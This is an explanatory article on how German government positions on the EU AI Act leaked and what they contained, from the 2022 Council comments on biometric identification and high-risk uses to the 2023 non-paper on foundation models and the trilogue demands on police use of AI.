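# netzpolitik.org and the leaked German government positions on the EU AI Act

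## How the German papers became public and who published them

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU's two lawmaking bodies, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, reached a political agreement on it in December 2023. In the Council, the governments of the 27 member states negotiate EU laws, much of the time in writing and out of public view. But several papers setting out Germany's positions on the Act became public through journalists, a civil rights group and, in one case, a law firm's website.

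The German news site netzpolitik.org, well known for disclosures of this kind, played a smaller part in the AI Act story than its reputation might suggest. The paper it published in full in 2023 came from the Council as a whole, and others published the German comments of 2022.

### netzpolitik.org

netzpolitik.org covers digital rights, surveillance and internet policy, mostly in German. The journalist Markus Beckedahl founded it in the early 2000s, and it lives mainly on donations from readers. Its habit is to print the document along with the story. In 2015 that habit made it famous: Germany's federal prosecutor investigated Beckedahl and his colleague Andre Meister for treason because they had published internal plans of the domestic intelligence service. Prosecutors dropped the case that August, after a public outcry.

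The site treats German government papers on EU laws the same way. When Berlin sent the Commission a long list of questions about "chat control", a planned EU law against child abuse images online, Reuter and Meister published the whole list. A research paper from the Bundestag (2025), Germany's federal parliament, cites netzpolitik.org as the place of publication for two draft police laws of June 2025.

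From 2021 to 2023, netzpolitik.org published one AI Act negotiating paper in full, the Council's. It is not known to have published Germany's own written comments from those years.

### How a government's position travels through the Council

The Commission sends a proposal to the Parliament and the Council at the same time. In the Council, a working party of national officials goes through the draft. For the AI Act, this was the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. The government holding the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months, redrafts the proposal to try to get the others to agree. Each redraft is called a compromise text. The other governments send line-by-line written comments, and the presidency redrafts the text again.

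Germany's comments of September 2022, which the Council circulated under the title *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), are a typical example. They fill a three-column table, with the presidency's text on the left, Germany's preferred wording in the middle and its remarks on the right. Many rows are empty. Where Germany wanted a change, it copied the sentence into the middle column and altered it, as it did with a passage on data protection that it thought lacked a reference to national law. The template forbids officials to merge or split cells, because that would make it harder to combine all the governments' comments afterwards.

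Under the Czech presidency, comments on the second compromise text were due on 2 September 2022. The third text came in two parts. According to a note of the Council of the European Union (2022), the presidency planned to present the second part on 29 September and asked the governments to indicate their "strongest points". The Council of the European Union's fourth compromise text (2022) is dated 19 October, and Germany submitted further comments on 8 November. Three days later the presidency sent out its final version, which took the latest written comments into account, as the news service Table.Media reported in *AI Act* (2022).

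Ministers adopted that text on 6 December 2022 as the general approach, the Council's position for negotiations with the Parliament. The Parliament settled its position in June 2023. The Council, Parliament and Commission then negotiated the final text in closed meetings known as the trilogue.

In a statement that the Council of the European Union circulated on 25 November 2022, Germany supported the presidency's text but saw "some need for improvements". It referred to its written comments of 8 November and asked for these points to be seriously considered in the coming trilogue with the Parliament. The comments therefore still mattered after Germany voted for the general approach, as a list of the changes Berlin hoped to secure.

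### Which papers came out, and through whom

No German paper is known from the first round of comments, in autumn 2021. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) combines comments from 17 governments in a table, but none from Germany, though a separate German paper could still exist. Germany had held an election that September and had no new government until December. In January 2022 Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe and collects EU documents, compiled a set of AI Act papers with comments from Portugal, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria and Slovakia, but none from Germany. Statewatch obtained several Commission presentations in the set through a formal request for access.

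The law firm Taylor Wessing has a copy of the German comments of 19 September 2022 on its website. The copy establishes what the comments say but not who first made them public, since it is unclear when and how the firm obtained it.

The publication of the 8 November comments is better documented. *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023), an article published on 10 January by the German tech site Basic Thinking, describes an English-language document dated 8 November and names Digitalcourage, a civil rights group from Bielefeld, as its publisher. *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence*, which also ran in German in the newspaper nd, credits Digitalcourage too and gives the day of publication as Monday, which was 9 January 2023. Germany's statement of 25 November cites comments dated 8 November, which confirms that the paper exists but not that every word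 of the published version is accurate.

Euractiv, a news outlet for EU policy, reports in its *Tech Brief* (2023) that it had also obtained German papers. These were detailed comments that Germany submitted in October 2022 and an internal paper of 2 December that the government had shared with the Bundestag before the ministers' meeting. The trade site Biometric Update relied on what Euractiv had seen for its article *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU’s AI Act, biometrics use*.

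The next German position to leak was in a joint non-paper that France, Germany and Italy circulated in November 2023. A non-paper is an informal position paper that does not formally bind the governments behind it. In this one, the three governments argued for lighter rules on foundation models, the large AI models on which many applications can run. Euractiv (2023) reported on a copy it had seen. Euronews (2023) relied on a copy seen by the news agency Reuters, and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) covered the agreement a day later. TIME reported in *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* that the three governments had shared the document with Parliament and Commission officials.

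netzpolitik.org's contribution came in December 2023, just after the deal. Maximilian Henning, in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, published in full a list of changes that the Council had demanded in the trilogue, mostly on bans and police exemptions. An English version, *The Member States’ Wish List*, appeared as well. The list gives the Council's collective demands and does not identify which government wanted what, so it cannot count as a German paper. Henning also mentions the push by France, Germany and Italy, but there he reports on the dispute and does not print their non-paper.

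| Date of paper | Paper | Author | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Five sets of comments (WK 13173, 13176, 13185, 13191 and 13348/2021) | Slovakia, Bulgaria, Belgium, Austria, Portugal | In Statewatch's collection, January 2022 |
| November 2021 | Combined comments (WK 14060/2021) | 17 states, without Germany | The Council opened parts of it on 25 January 2022 |
| 19 September 2022 | Comments on the second compromise text (WK 12224/2022) | Germany | Copy on Taylor Wessing's site; first publisher and date unknown |
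| October 2022 | Written comments (number unknown) | Germany | Euractiv reported on them in January 2023 |
| 8 November 2022 | Written comments (number unknown) | Germany | Digitalcourage published them on 9 January 2023 |
| 25 November 2022 | Statement on the general approach (14954/22 ADD 1) | Germany | On the Council's document server; release date unknown |
| 2 December 2022 | Internal paper for the Bundestag | German government | Euractiv reported on it in January 2023 |
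| November 2023 | Non-paper on foundation models | France, Germany, Italy | Euractiv and Reuters reported on it by 19 November 2023 |
| December 2023 | List of trilogue demands | Council | netzpolitik.org published it in full in December 2023 |

It is unknown who passed the papers on. Digitalcourage's source has not been identified, and neither Euractiv's *Tech Brief* nor Henning names a source. Many people had legitimate copies, because written comments go to every government in the working party, the paper of 2 December went to the Bundestag, and the non-paper went to two other EU institutions. Leaks continued after the deal. At a briefing on 25 January 2024, an editor of the Science Media Center (2024) remarked that the near-final text of the Act had leaked that Monday.

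### What LIMITE restricts

The German comments of September 2022 are marked LIMITE on the cover, the Council's label for papers meant for limited distribution. This marking is separate from the EU's secrecy classifications, which run from "restricted" to "top secret". Under the Council's guidelines, officials may share a LIMITE paper within national administrations and the EU institutions, but may not give it to the press or post it on the open internet without authorisation. National parliaments can also receive LIMITE papers. The Austrian parliament's record of the Council of the European Union's fourth compromise text (2022) shows that parliament received this LIMITE document on the day it was issued.

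Any EU citizen or resident can request the paper, whatever its marking, and the Council must then assess its content under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on access to documents. Access is the default under this law. Article 4(3) allows a refusal while a decision is still pending if disclosure would "seriously undermine" the institution's decision-making, unless an overriding public interest justifies release. Article 4(2) protects legal advice, among other things. A member state may ask the Council not to release its paper without its agreement, but it must base any objection on one of the Regulation's exceptions.

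The EU's General Court considered how far Article 4(3) protects working-party papers in *De Capitani v Council*, decided on 25 January 2023, sixteen days after Digitalcourage's publication. Emilio De Capitani, a former European Parliament official, had asked for working-party documents on a law that makes large companies disclose where they pay income tax. The Council released some and withheld others, arguing that disclosure would harm the negotiations. The Court accepted that the exception can apply to legislative documents, but annulled the refusal because the Council had not shown a specific and foreseeable harm. It found that the Council could not withhold a paper merely because it came from a working party or recorded a government's provisional view.

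Germany's AI Act comments are papers of the same kind, so the judgment's reasoning fits them closely. But the judgment did not require the Council to publish such papers as they come in, and requesting them takes time. The Council has 15 working days to give its first answer and can extend that deadline. Someone who asked for the German comments on 8 November 2022, the day Germany submitted them, might not have received a reply until the end of the month, well after the presidency closed its text on 11 November.

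### The dispute over secrecy

Governments defend confidential negotiation by saying they need to be able to propose an idea and later withdraw it. They argue that if every draft position were public, a delegation that compromised would look defeated at home, and lobbyists would know whom to pressure. Germany's comments of September 2022 lend this some support, because they were not a settled position. The government called its views preliminary and reserved its position on biometric identification because discussions were still going on.

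The EU's courts have rejected the argument. In an earlier case, *Council v Access Info Europe*, the Council had released governments' proposals on a draft law with the governments' names blacked out. Statewatch posted the version with the names long before the case ended. The General Court held in 2011 that the public can understand that the author of a proposal may later change it, and the Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2013.

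Voters, however, cannot hold a government to account for positions they cannot see. Members of the Bundestag argued similarly when they questioned the government about its aims for the trilogue, saying that these positions mattered to broad parts of society, in internal security, education, culture and the media. On 8 November 2022, for example, AlgorithmWatch wrote to the German government on behalf of 24 organisations, in *Biometric Surveillance in Publicly Accessible Spaces* (2022), asking it to keep its coalition promise to rule out biometric identification in public spaces through EU law. The government's comments to the Council, dated the same day, accepted part of what the groups wanted to stop. The public could compare the promise with the comments only two months later, when the general approach was already a month old and, as Basic Thinking observed, Berlin had less influence on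 the outcome than before.

The Council's later conduct somewhat weakens the case for secrecy. Its own document server now holds AI Act comments from Ireland, Hungary and Belgium, still marked LIMITE, and Germany's comments on the Data Act (2022), another EU digital law. It even holds an opinion on the AI Act by the Council's legal service, *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2022), in which a footnote reserves the Council's rights against anyone who publishes it without permission.

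Releasing documents during a negotiation differs from releasing them afterwards, but the Council did not treat all ongoing negotiations alike. On 22 November 2022, when Germany's AI Act comments were not yet public, the Council of the European Union (2022) circulated member states' comments on a draft law on political advertising, four days after the working party had met. That paper has no LIMITE mark, and the Austrian parliament registered it the same day.

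## Germany's written comments to the Council in 2022

Critics later compared Germany's comments with a sentence in its coalition agreement of December 2021, in which the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the liberal FDP said that European law should exclude biometric recognition in public spaces and automated state scoring systems. In another passage, quoted by Basic Thinking, the parties rejected blanket video surveillance and the use of biometrics for surveillance. Konstantin Macher of Digitalcourage called this an "important milestone" in *New German government calls for European ban on biometric mass surveillance*, an article by the digital rights network EDRi.

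The promise still looked intact in March 2022, when Christian Meyer-Seitz, a head of department in the justice ministry, confirmed to the Bundestag's digital committee that Germany would not use AI for remote biometric identification, as Table.Media reported. But this commitment concerned German practice, and Germany could keep it without changing the draft Act, which let each country decide whether its police could use the exceptions to the ban. Table.Media ran the story under a headline about Germany wanting an extra chapter for security agencies.

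By September the government was disclosing less. The opposition CDU/CSU had asked what position it was taking on biometrics in the Council. The reply, dated 1 September, a day before the Council's deadline for comments, was published as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Vorhaben der Bundesregierung bei der Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2022). The government quoted the coalition agreement as the basis of its stance, but it answered the biometrics question and thirteen others together, saying that ministries were still agreeing a position.

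No German paper is known from 2021 because, according to the reply, the outgoing government submitted no comments and left the matter to its successor.

### The September comments

The comments that the Council of the European Union circulated on 19 September are long and range from corrections of definitions to proposals for new bans. Germany repeated its reservation on biometric identification at least six times.

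Germany's most consequential comment on Article 2, which sets out what the law covers, referred to a separate position paper with "necessary diverging regulations" for public administration, especially police and migration authorities. Officials left the placeholder "[TITLE]" where the paper's name should have been.

Germany also wanted room for stricter national law on the protection of minors and on employment. It argued that the Act must not become a "regulatory ceiling" for employment, since general rules might not suit a relationship in which one side has much more power. It also wanted a wider exemption for national security. The draft exempted AI systems sold or used for military, defence or security purposes, and Germany asked for the text to make clear that developing them was exempt too.

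Germany's comments on the definitions in Article 3 are mostly about legal certainty. The presidency had described an AI system as one that operates with "a certain level of autonomy". Germany objected that nobody would know where the threshold lay until the EU's Court of Justice ruled on it. It proposed "elements of autonomy" instead, because a system either has such elements or does not. That test is simpler, but it probably covers more software. Germany also wanted to take the definition of biometric data from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and to define "risk", which the draft used throughout without explanation.

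Articles 4a to 4c dealt with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many different tasks. Whether a system counted as general-purpose depended on what its provider intended, and Germany asked who would establish that intention and when. Article 4b applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that "may be used" for high-risk purposes. Germany warned that a provider could avoid these requirements by putting a disclaimer in its terms and conditions.

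Article 4c exempted providers who had explicitly excluded high-risk uses in good faith. Germany left the rows for Article 4c blank, but it did raise the case of an employer who uses a general image recognition system to analyse applicants' photos. The employer is not a provider and the provider never planned this use, so Germany asked how anyone would ensure that the high-risk requirements were met.

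#### New bans

Article 5 lists the practices the Act prohibits. The presidency's draft banned police from using real-time biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions for finding victims and missing children, averting serious threats and terrorist attacks, and tracking down people suspected or convicted of serious crimes. Germany remarked that real-time identification in public "must be ruled out by European law", but that retrospective identification, for example when police evaluate evidence, must not be ruled out. It made this remark in the comments column and proposed no new wording, so the exceptions stayed in the text.

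It was more concrete about four other practices, for which it drafted new bans:

- AI systems that replace human judges in deciding cases on the merits. Germany considered it insufficient to classify these as high-risk.
- Police systems that assess the risk of an individual offending or reoffending.
- Systems that public authorities use as lie detectors or to detect a person's emotional state.
- Comprehensive, systematic surveillance of employees without a specific reason, where the psychological pressure significantly restricts their self-determination.

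Germany gave its most detailed reasons for the proposed ban on employee-monitoring software. Such software can track almost everything an employee does at a computer, estimate how likely each person is to quit and flag those who may be spreading negative sentiment. The proposed ban is narrow, however, because it would not cover employers who have a specific reason for the monitoring.

The draft also banned social scoring by public authorities, which the second half of the coalition's promise had addressed. Germany wanted an assurance that this ban would not affect security background checks or the large EU databases used for border control, migration and policing. It did not try to extend the ban.

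#### The high-risk list

Most of the Act's obligations apply to "high-risk" systems, which companies may sell only if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. The presidency had added a filter in Article 6(3), under which a listed system would be high-risk only if its output took effect without human validation, or was more than "purely accessory" to a human decision.

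Germany asked for the filter to be deleted. It argued that a provider cannot know how each customer will use its system, and would not even have to document how it had reached its classification. A week later, the SPD's parliamentary group backed this objection in its press release *KI-Regulierung als Chance für Vertrauen und Wettbewerb* (2022), so this part of the German position was public long before the leaks.

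Elsewhere in the comments, however, Germany supported the idea behind the filter. It welcomed a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) that gave weight to human decisions, because this would help to stress that a human official makes the final decision in policing. It also cited human validation to argue that predictive maintenance and similar industrial software should not be high-risk. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the request for deletion. The most likely explanation is that different ministries filled in different rows.

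Germany wanted to add several uses to the list, including emotion recognition, access to housing, debt collection, personalised pricing, flood warnings and the control of heavily polluting industrial plants. It also wanted broader coverage of software that allocates tasks to workers, since minute-by-minute instructions can wear people down even when the software does not use their personal traits. It opposed letting the Commission remove uses from the list.

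Germany also wanted to narrow some entries, by limiting the one on insurance to health and long-term care and by defining more tightly those on assessing evidence in criminal cases and examining asylum applications. It was also concerned that the entry on police profiling might cover the offices that analyse reports of suspicious financial transactions.

Germany asked for the EU's register of high-risk systems to name the public authorities using them. It also wanted people affected by AI to have their own rights under the Act, including the option of collective lawsuits, but added that some of these rights might need to be restricted in cases involving the police.

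### The November comments

Much of the paper of 8 November, which Digitalcourage published two months later, repeated earlier positions. The paper's key sentence, which Basic Thinking quotes in German, matches the September remark on retrospective identification almost word for word. The government had therefore put this wording in writing at least seven weeks before the 24 organisations sent their open letter.

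| Subject | Presidency's text of July 2022 | Germany in September | Germany on 8 November, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification in public | Banned for police, with exceptions | EU law must rule it out; position reserved | EU law should rule it out |
| Retrospective identification | High-risk | EU law must not rule it out | EU law must not rule it out |
| Predicting reoffending | High-risk | Ban for police | Ban |
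| Lie detectors | High-risk for police and migration authorities | Ban for public authorities | "Excluded", most likely meaning a ban |
| Debtors and housing applicants | No specific entry | High-risk | "Excluded", meaning uncertain |
| National rules on AI at work | No specific clause | Explicitly allowed | Explicitly allowed |

The uncertainty in the table comes from an English report. According to *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence*, Germany wanted lie detectors "completely excluded from the regulation". Taken literally, this means the Act would not cover lie detectors and would leave authorities free to use them.

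However, Germany almost certainly wanted to ban them. Its September wording placed them on the list of prohibited practices. Biometric Update, drawing on Euractiv's reporting, also writes that Germany wanted to ban authorities from using them. Euractiv's *Tech Brief* states that in November Germany repeated its October positions, which were close to the Parliament's on emotion recognition.

According to the same report, Berlin wanted EU law to "exclude" the scoring of debtors and of claims to social housing. In September, Germany had asked only for debt collection and access to housing to be classed as high-risk. It may have hardened its position, or the report's wording may blur the difference between a ban and strict regulation. Loose wording is more likely, because the reason given in the report, that the people affected need particular protection, resembles Germany's September argument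 for high-risk status.

Biometric Update describes a single ban on AI that replaces human judges in assessing whether someone will commit or repeat a crime. In September, however, there were two separate bans, one protecting judges' decisions and the other stopping police from making forecasts about individuals.

The German trade union confederation DGB was pleased that the November paper supported allowing specific national rules on employment, as the unions had proposed.

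The *Tech Brief* found some new points in the more recent German documents, which include the November comments and the paper of 2 December for the Bundestag. On general-purpose AI, Germany's main concern in September had been that providers might escape regulation. It now stressed the burden on providers, warned that the draft could make companies hold back investment and innovation, and asked for predictable and proportionate requirements.

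Germany also wanted more flexibility to use military algorithms for civilian purposes, for instance when the armed forces help after a natural disaster. Under the July draft, a military system would have come under the Act as soon as someone used it for civilian or humanitarian work.

### Separate rules for police and migration authorities

The draft Act treated many police, migration and asylum uses of AI as high-risk. High-risk systems are allowed if they meet the requirements and pass an assessment beforehand, as the German government explained in its answer to the Bundestag. *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence* overstates the restriction by saying that the draft allowed these uses only in exceptional cases. Although the draft allowed these uses under those conditions, Germany and other governments lobbied to take the authorities' use of AI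 out of the regulation and deal with it in a separate law.

The paper in which Germany made its case in 2022 is not among the known leaks, but the September comments give some of its reasoning. Germany argued that existing laws already governed the large EU databases for borders and policing, and that new duties under the AI Act could conflict with them. It also wanted rules that would keep public administration workable. These are reasonable arguments for adjusting particular duties, but they do not explain why the authorities needed a separate law. If the Act had excluded the authorities before such a law existed, its safeguards would not have applied to them in the meantime.

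AlgorithmWatch took the opposite view, arguing that the thresholds should be especially high in policing, migration and asylum because the people affected can hardly defend themselves and often already face discrimination.

When ministers adopted the general approach in December 2022, AlgorithmWatch criticised its wide-ranging exemptions for security authorities and held the German government responsible for failing to protect people. The published papers give a single German position, so they do not show which ministry wanted the exemptions. The economy and justice ministries formally led the negotiations, and the digital ministry represented Germany when ministers met. The contrast between Meyer-Seitz's assurance in March and the open reservations in September suggests the ministries were struggling to agree.

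### A broken promise or a step towards the Parliament

The open letter of 8 November is a good measure of how far Germany's position fell short of the coalition's promise. AlgorithmWatch and the other signatories named four gaps in the Council's draft ban. The ban covered only real-time identification, and it bound only the police and those acting for them, which left other authorities and private companies free to use it. Its exceptions undermined it, and governments could avoid it by invoking national security.

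Germany had opposed the groups on the first gap, since it wanted to keep retrospective identification legal. Its general remark sounds close to what the groups wanted on the second and third, as it mentions neither the police nor any exceptions. But in September Germany had offered no wording to turn the remark into law. On national security, it had asked for a wider exemption.

Digitalcourage concluded that the government was breaking its promise. The coalition agreement supports this, since it referred to biometric recognition in public spaces without distinguishing between live and later identification. The coalition had also promised to protect anonymity in public, which people filmed in a station or at a demonstration lose in either case. This is true even if one argues that searching recorded footage after a crime is not surveillance in a public space.

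Germany also had a practical reason to keep the method legal. Its police already compared images of unknown suspects with the faces of 3.6 million people in a Federal Criminal Police Office database, and could do so in the investigations that followed New Year's Eve in Berlin.

Euractiv compared Germany with the rest of the Council and reached a more favourable verdict. Its *Tech Brief* found Berlin's views near the Parliament's on which systems should count as high-risk, on how police and employers may use AI, and on software that recognises people or their emotions. The September comments support this on most points, especially the four new bans and the attempt to delete the Article 6(3) filter.

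Germany and the Parliament agreed only partly on biometrics, because the Parliament was moving towards a ban that also covered retrospective identification. The two readings of Germany's position are compatible, since a government can fall short of its own programme and still be stricter than most of its partners. heise online's *AI Regulation* counted Germany among those calling for a general ban on biometric mass surveillance, though Germany's comments did not go that far.

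Euractiv's reading looks weaker given Germany's request for a separate law, which would have moved police and migration authorities away from the rules the Parliament wanted to tighten. Germany's conduct in the Council weakens it further. Table.Media's *AI Act still about details* (2022) reports that Germany's permanent representative agreed to the presidency's text on 18 November along with the others, though Germany still hoped for adjustments. The text allowed police to use remote biometric identification in public where strictly necessary, which Germany had said EU law must rule out.

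The Council of the European Union's *Statement by Germany* (2022), with which the government backed the text a week later, does not name any improvement the government wanted. It also does not mention biometric identification, the subject of the coalition's promise.

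## The 2023 papers on foundation models and police use of AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days after Germany's statement in support of the Council's text. That text had rules for general-purpose AI systems, but none specifically for the large models they are built on. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for the companies that develop these foundation models. By November Germany, France and Italy were trying to keep those duties out of the Act.

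### A code of conduct instead of a law

In a two-page joint non-paper, the three governments accepted that the EU needed a comprehensive AI law, but wanted it to regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They saw the risk in what people use a model for, so they could accept rules for general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, but opposed statutory rules for the underlying models, such as GPT-4.

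The governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models. The mandatory part was that developers would have to provide a model card for every foundation model, a short document describing how it works, what it can do and where its limits lie. A card should include, for example, the number of parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

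An AI governance body could help to write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report developers who broke the code, and the authority would make suspected violations public. Sanctions would be possible only after an observation period and an impact assessment, and only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and failed to correct reported breaches. The clause on sanctions refers only to transparency, although the cards also had to cover security.

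Jascha Bareis, a researcher in Karlsruhe, asked how a rule can be mandatory if nobody enforces it. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis 2023) described the proposal as lofty principles with no external check. That goes a little too far, since publishing suspected violations is a limited check. But the governments wrote only that the new body "could" check the cards, so a developer with a misleading card would have risked little more than embarrassment.

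The governments' main reason was economic: they wanted European companies to have a place in the global AI race and saw unnecessary paperwork as an obstacle. The digital industry association Bitkom gave a fuller argument on 23 November in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023). Its president, Ralf Wintergerst, said that a model's size does not show how risky it is, and that a developer cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of everything others build on a model.

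Bareis countered this kind of reasoning by arguing that a security gap or bias in one model spreads to all the applications built on it. The proposal would also leave the costs of compliance and liability with thousands of smaller companies and public agencies further down the chain. Both sides have a point, because the company that builds an application knows how it will be used and the developer knows the model. The case for binding duties on developers is strongest where only they have the information, such as how they trained and tested a model.

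### The walkout of 10 November

The talks had broken down before the non-paper was written. The Parliament and the Spanish presidency had proposed a tiered approach, with stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models, including red-teaming before release and outside audits afterwards. At a technical meeting on Friday, 10 November, the Parliament's representatives walked out together. Table.Media reported that they left because the presidency had no clear negotiating mandate. netzpolitik.org, citing Euractiv, attributed the walkout to French, German and Italian opposition to any hard rules for foundation models. The two explanations are compatible, since the presidency could hardly promise rules that the governments of the EU's three largest countries had just rejected.

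Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was on the Parliament's side. In *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, he recalled that as they left, he gave the Act "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing.

The non-paper put the three governments' position in writing about a week later. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) quotes a Parliament official as saying, "This is a declaration of war." Table.Media expected that statutory rules for foundation models would now fail to get a qualified majority in the Council. A blocking minority there requires at least four governments, but France, Germany and Italy have almost half of the EU's population between them, so one more government would have been enough. The presidency thanked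 the three governments for their contribution and kept looking for an agreement.

Politico was the first to publish the non-paper, behind a paywall. A day later netzpolitik.org published the complete English text for free beneath Köver's article *Deutschland will Basis-Modelle wie ChatGPT nicht regulieren*. The site also published the Council's December list, another AI Act negotiating paper, in full that year, but only the non-paper has Germany's name on it.

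Köver wrote that parts of the text sounded as if AI companies had drafted it themselves. The article also noted that US President Joe Biden had just imposed duties on developers of foundation models, although the US government had long been friendly to the country's technology companies.

### What Berlin had told the Bundestag in August

Three months earlier, the German government had not committed itself. In paper 20/8179, dated 31 August, it answered a long list of questions from the Left party's parliamentary group (Bundesregierung, 2023). It said it did not currently regard foundation models as high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list is based on purpose and a foundation model has no specific purpose. It also thought it wrong to class all generative AI as high-risk.

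The non-paper later used the same reasoning, but in August the government had not yet reached the same conclusion. It was still examining requirements for generative AI, which were to be proportionate and workable along the whole supply chain, without deterring development in Europe. It described the debate as mostly a choice between the Council's rules for general-purpose systems and the Parliament's rules for foundation models, but did not choose between them. Asked whether developers should disclose their use of copyrighted training material, it replied that ministries were still working out a position. It did not mention self-regulation in its answer on foundation models.

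The November position does not follow from the August reasoning, because a law can leave foundation models off the high-risk list and still give their developers other binding duties, as the final Act does.

### Lobbying and its influence

Bitkom supported the three governments outright. The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 smaller companies, supported them with a reservation. It agreed that the Act should concentrate on applications, and it opposed sorting models by the computing power behind them. But many of its members build products on other companies' models, and it warned that without proper documentation these firms would face liability risks they could not manage. It therefore wanted a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for model developers. On this point it was closer to Bareis than to Bitkom.

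The dispute over influence centres on two start-ups that develop language models, Aleph Alpha from Heidelberg and Mistral from Paris. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counts 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing took part in such meetings. The company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, was also a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg in August. Lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl show that Aleph Alpha wanted the Act to regulate applications but not models.

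According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the company first entered the Bundestag's lobby register on 17 August 2023. This was some weeks after the period of these meetings began, but the date alone does not prove a breach, because the duty to register depends on how regularly a company lobbies.

Andrulis made the same demand in public. During a visit to the economy ministry, he said that basic technology needed no regulation at all, according to a Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung report cited by Köver. At the AI summit in Bletchley Park in early November, Habeck said that "we" wanted to regulate possible uses, not the technology. Wissing defended the three-country agreement in similar words.

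Access and similar wording are good evidence that the government heard the company, but weaker evidence that the company changed the government's mind. The Commission's original 2021 design already included the idea of regulating uses, and German papers from late 2022 already warned of burdens on providers of general-purpose AI. The meetings could more plausibly explain why the government, undecided in August, opposed binding rules by November, but no known document shows this.

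The French evidence is more direct, though it does not concern the non-paper itself. Stanislas Polu, founder of the start-up Dust, attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron to which Mistral was also invited. Polu wrote afterwards that for the first time he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce something based on it the next. Mistral's chief lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's state secretary for digital affairs until 2022. He had called for more regulation while in office, but at Mistral he said the Act could "kill" the company.

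Corporate Europe Observatory has given more than one account of who was decisive. *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, published in December 2023, attributed the three governments' turnaround to the large American companies. Three months later the group wrote that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had been decisive. Its figures for industry's share of meetings about AI, 86 percent in the earlier article and 78 percent in the later one, cover meetings with senior Commission officials, so they show little about lobbying in Berlin.

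In their known comments, the companies discussed the final Act but did not address the accusation. Arthur Mensch of Mistral called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis was pleased with "significant improvements on the finish line". The ministers defended the policy as friendly to innovation. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The deal was hard to reconcile with the argument about European independence, and Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf.

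### The Council's list on biometrics and policing

Foundation models were the easier part of the December talks. According to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, negotiators had provisional terms on them by early Thursday, 7 December. The police provisions then delayed the deal. The list that netzpolitik.org published after the deal comes from this later phase.

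The document sets out the position of the whole Council, so it does not show how Germany voted. Only part of it consists of the Council's own demands, as notes in the text mark several passages as draft agreements with the Parliament or as compromises by the Commission.

The August answer is the nearest evidence of Germany's own view in 2023, but it is limited. Asked about emotion recognition, the German government said ministries were still coordinating, although Germany had proposed in September 2022 that public authorities be banned from using it. The government denied that its stance on retrospective identification broke the coalition agreement, and said any use by the German state would need a constitutional legal basis. It avoided the question of whether each country should be free to allow real-time identification.

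**Biometric categorisation** means sorting people into groups by their faces or other bodily features. The Council accepted a ban on doing this by race, political opinion, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation, but wanted an exception where the characteristic was directly linked to a specific crime or threat. A note gives religiously and politically motivated crimes as examples. Henning reports that the Parliament had wanted a ban unless the people concerned agreed beforehand.

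The final Act, published by the Council of the European Union (2024), does not contain the Council's exception. It instead says the ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read on its own, the last phrase could exempt a good deal of police use. The accompanying recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, suggests something narrower, such as sorting images by hair or eye colour. The ban also applies only if five conditions are all met, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* warns that developers might design systems to avoid explicitly inferring a sensitive trait while reaching a similar result.

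The Council proposed banning emotion recognition only at work and in education, with an exception for medical or safety reasons, and the final Act has almost the same wording. The ban does not cover the police lie detectors that Germany had wanted to ban in 2022.

The Council moved furthest on retrospective identification. It wanted to class the method as high-risk and have users notify the supervisory authorities, while the Parliament demanded a court's approval. The final rule, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires police searching for a suspected or convicted person to request approval within 48 hours from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding. They do not need approval to make an initial identification of a potential suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. This is a large exception, because identifying unknown people is a main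 reason to use the technology.

The Act also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. Early reports of the deal mentioned only serious crimes, but the final article does not limit searches to them. Countries may pass stricter laws. After later amendments, this article applies to such systems only from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

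For **real-time identification** by police in public spaces, the Council's list and the final Act both keep the structure of the 2022 draft, a ban with exceptions that each country can choose to use. The differences are in the details:

- The Council wanted to let police in urgent cases begin without a judge's approval and request it within 48 hours. The Act allows 24 hours, but also accepts approval from an independent administrative authority.
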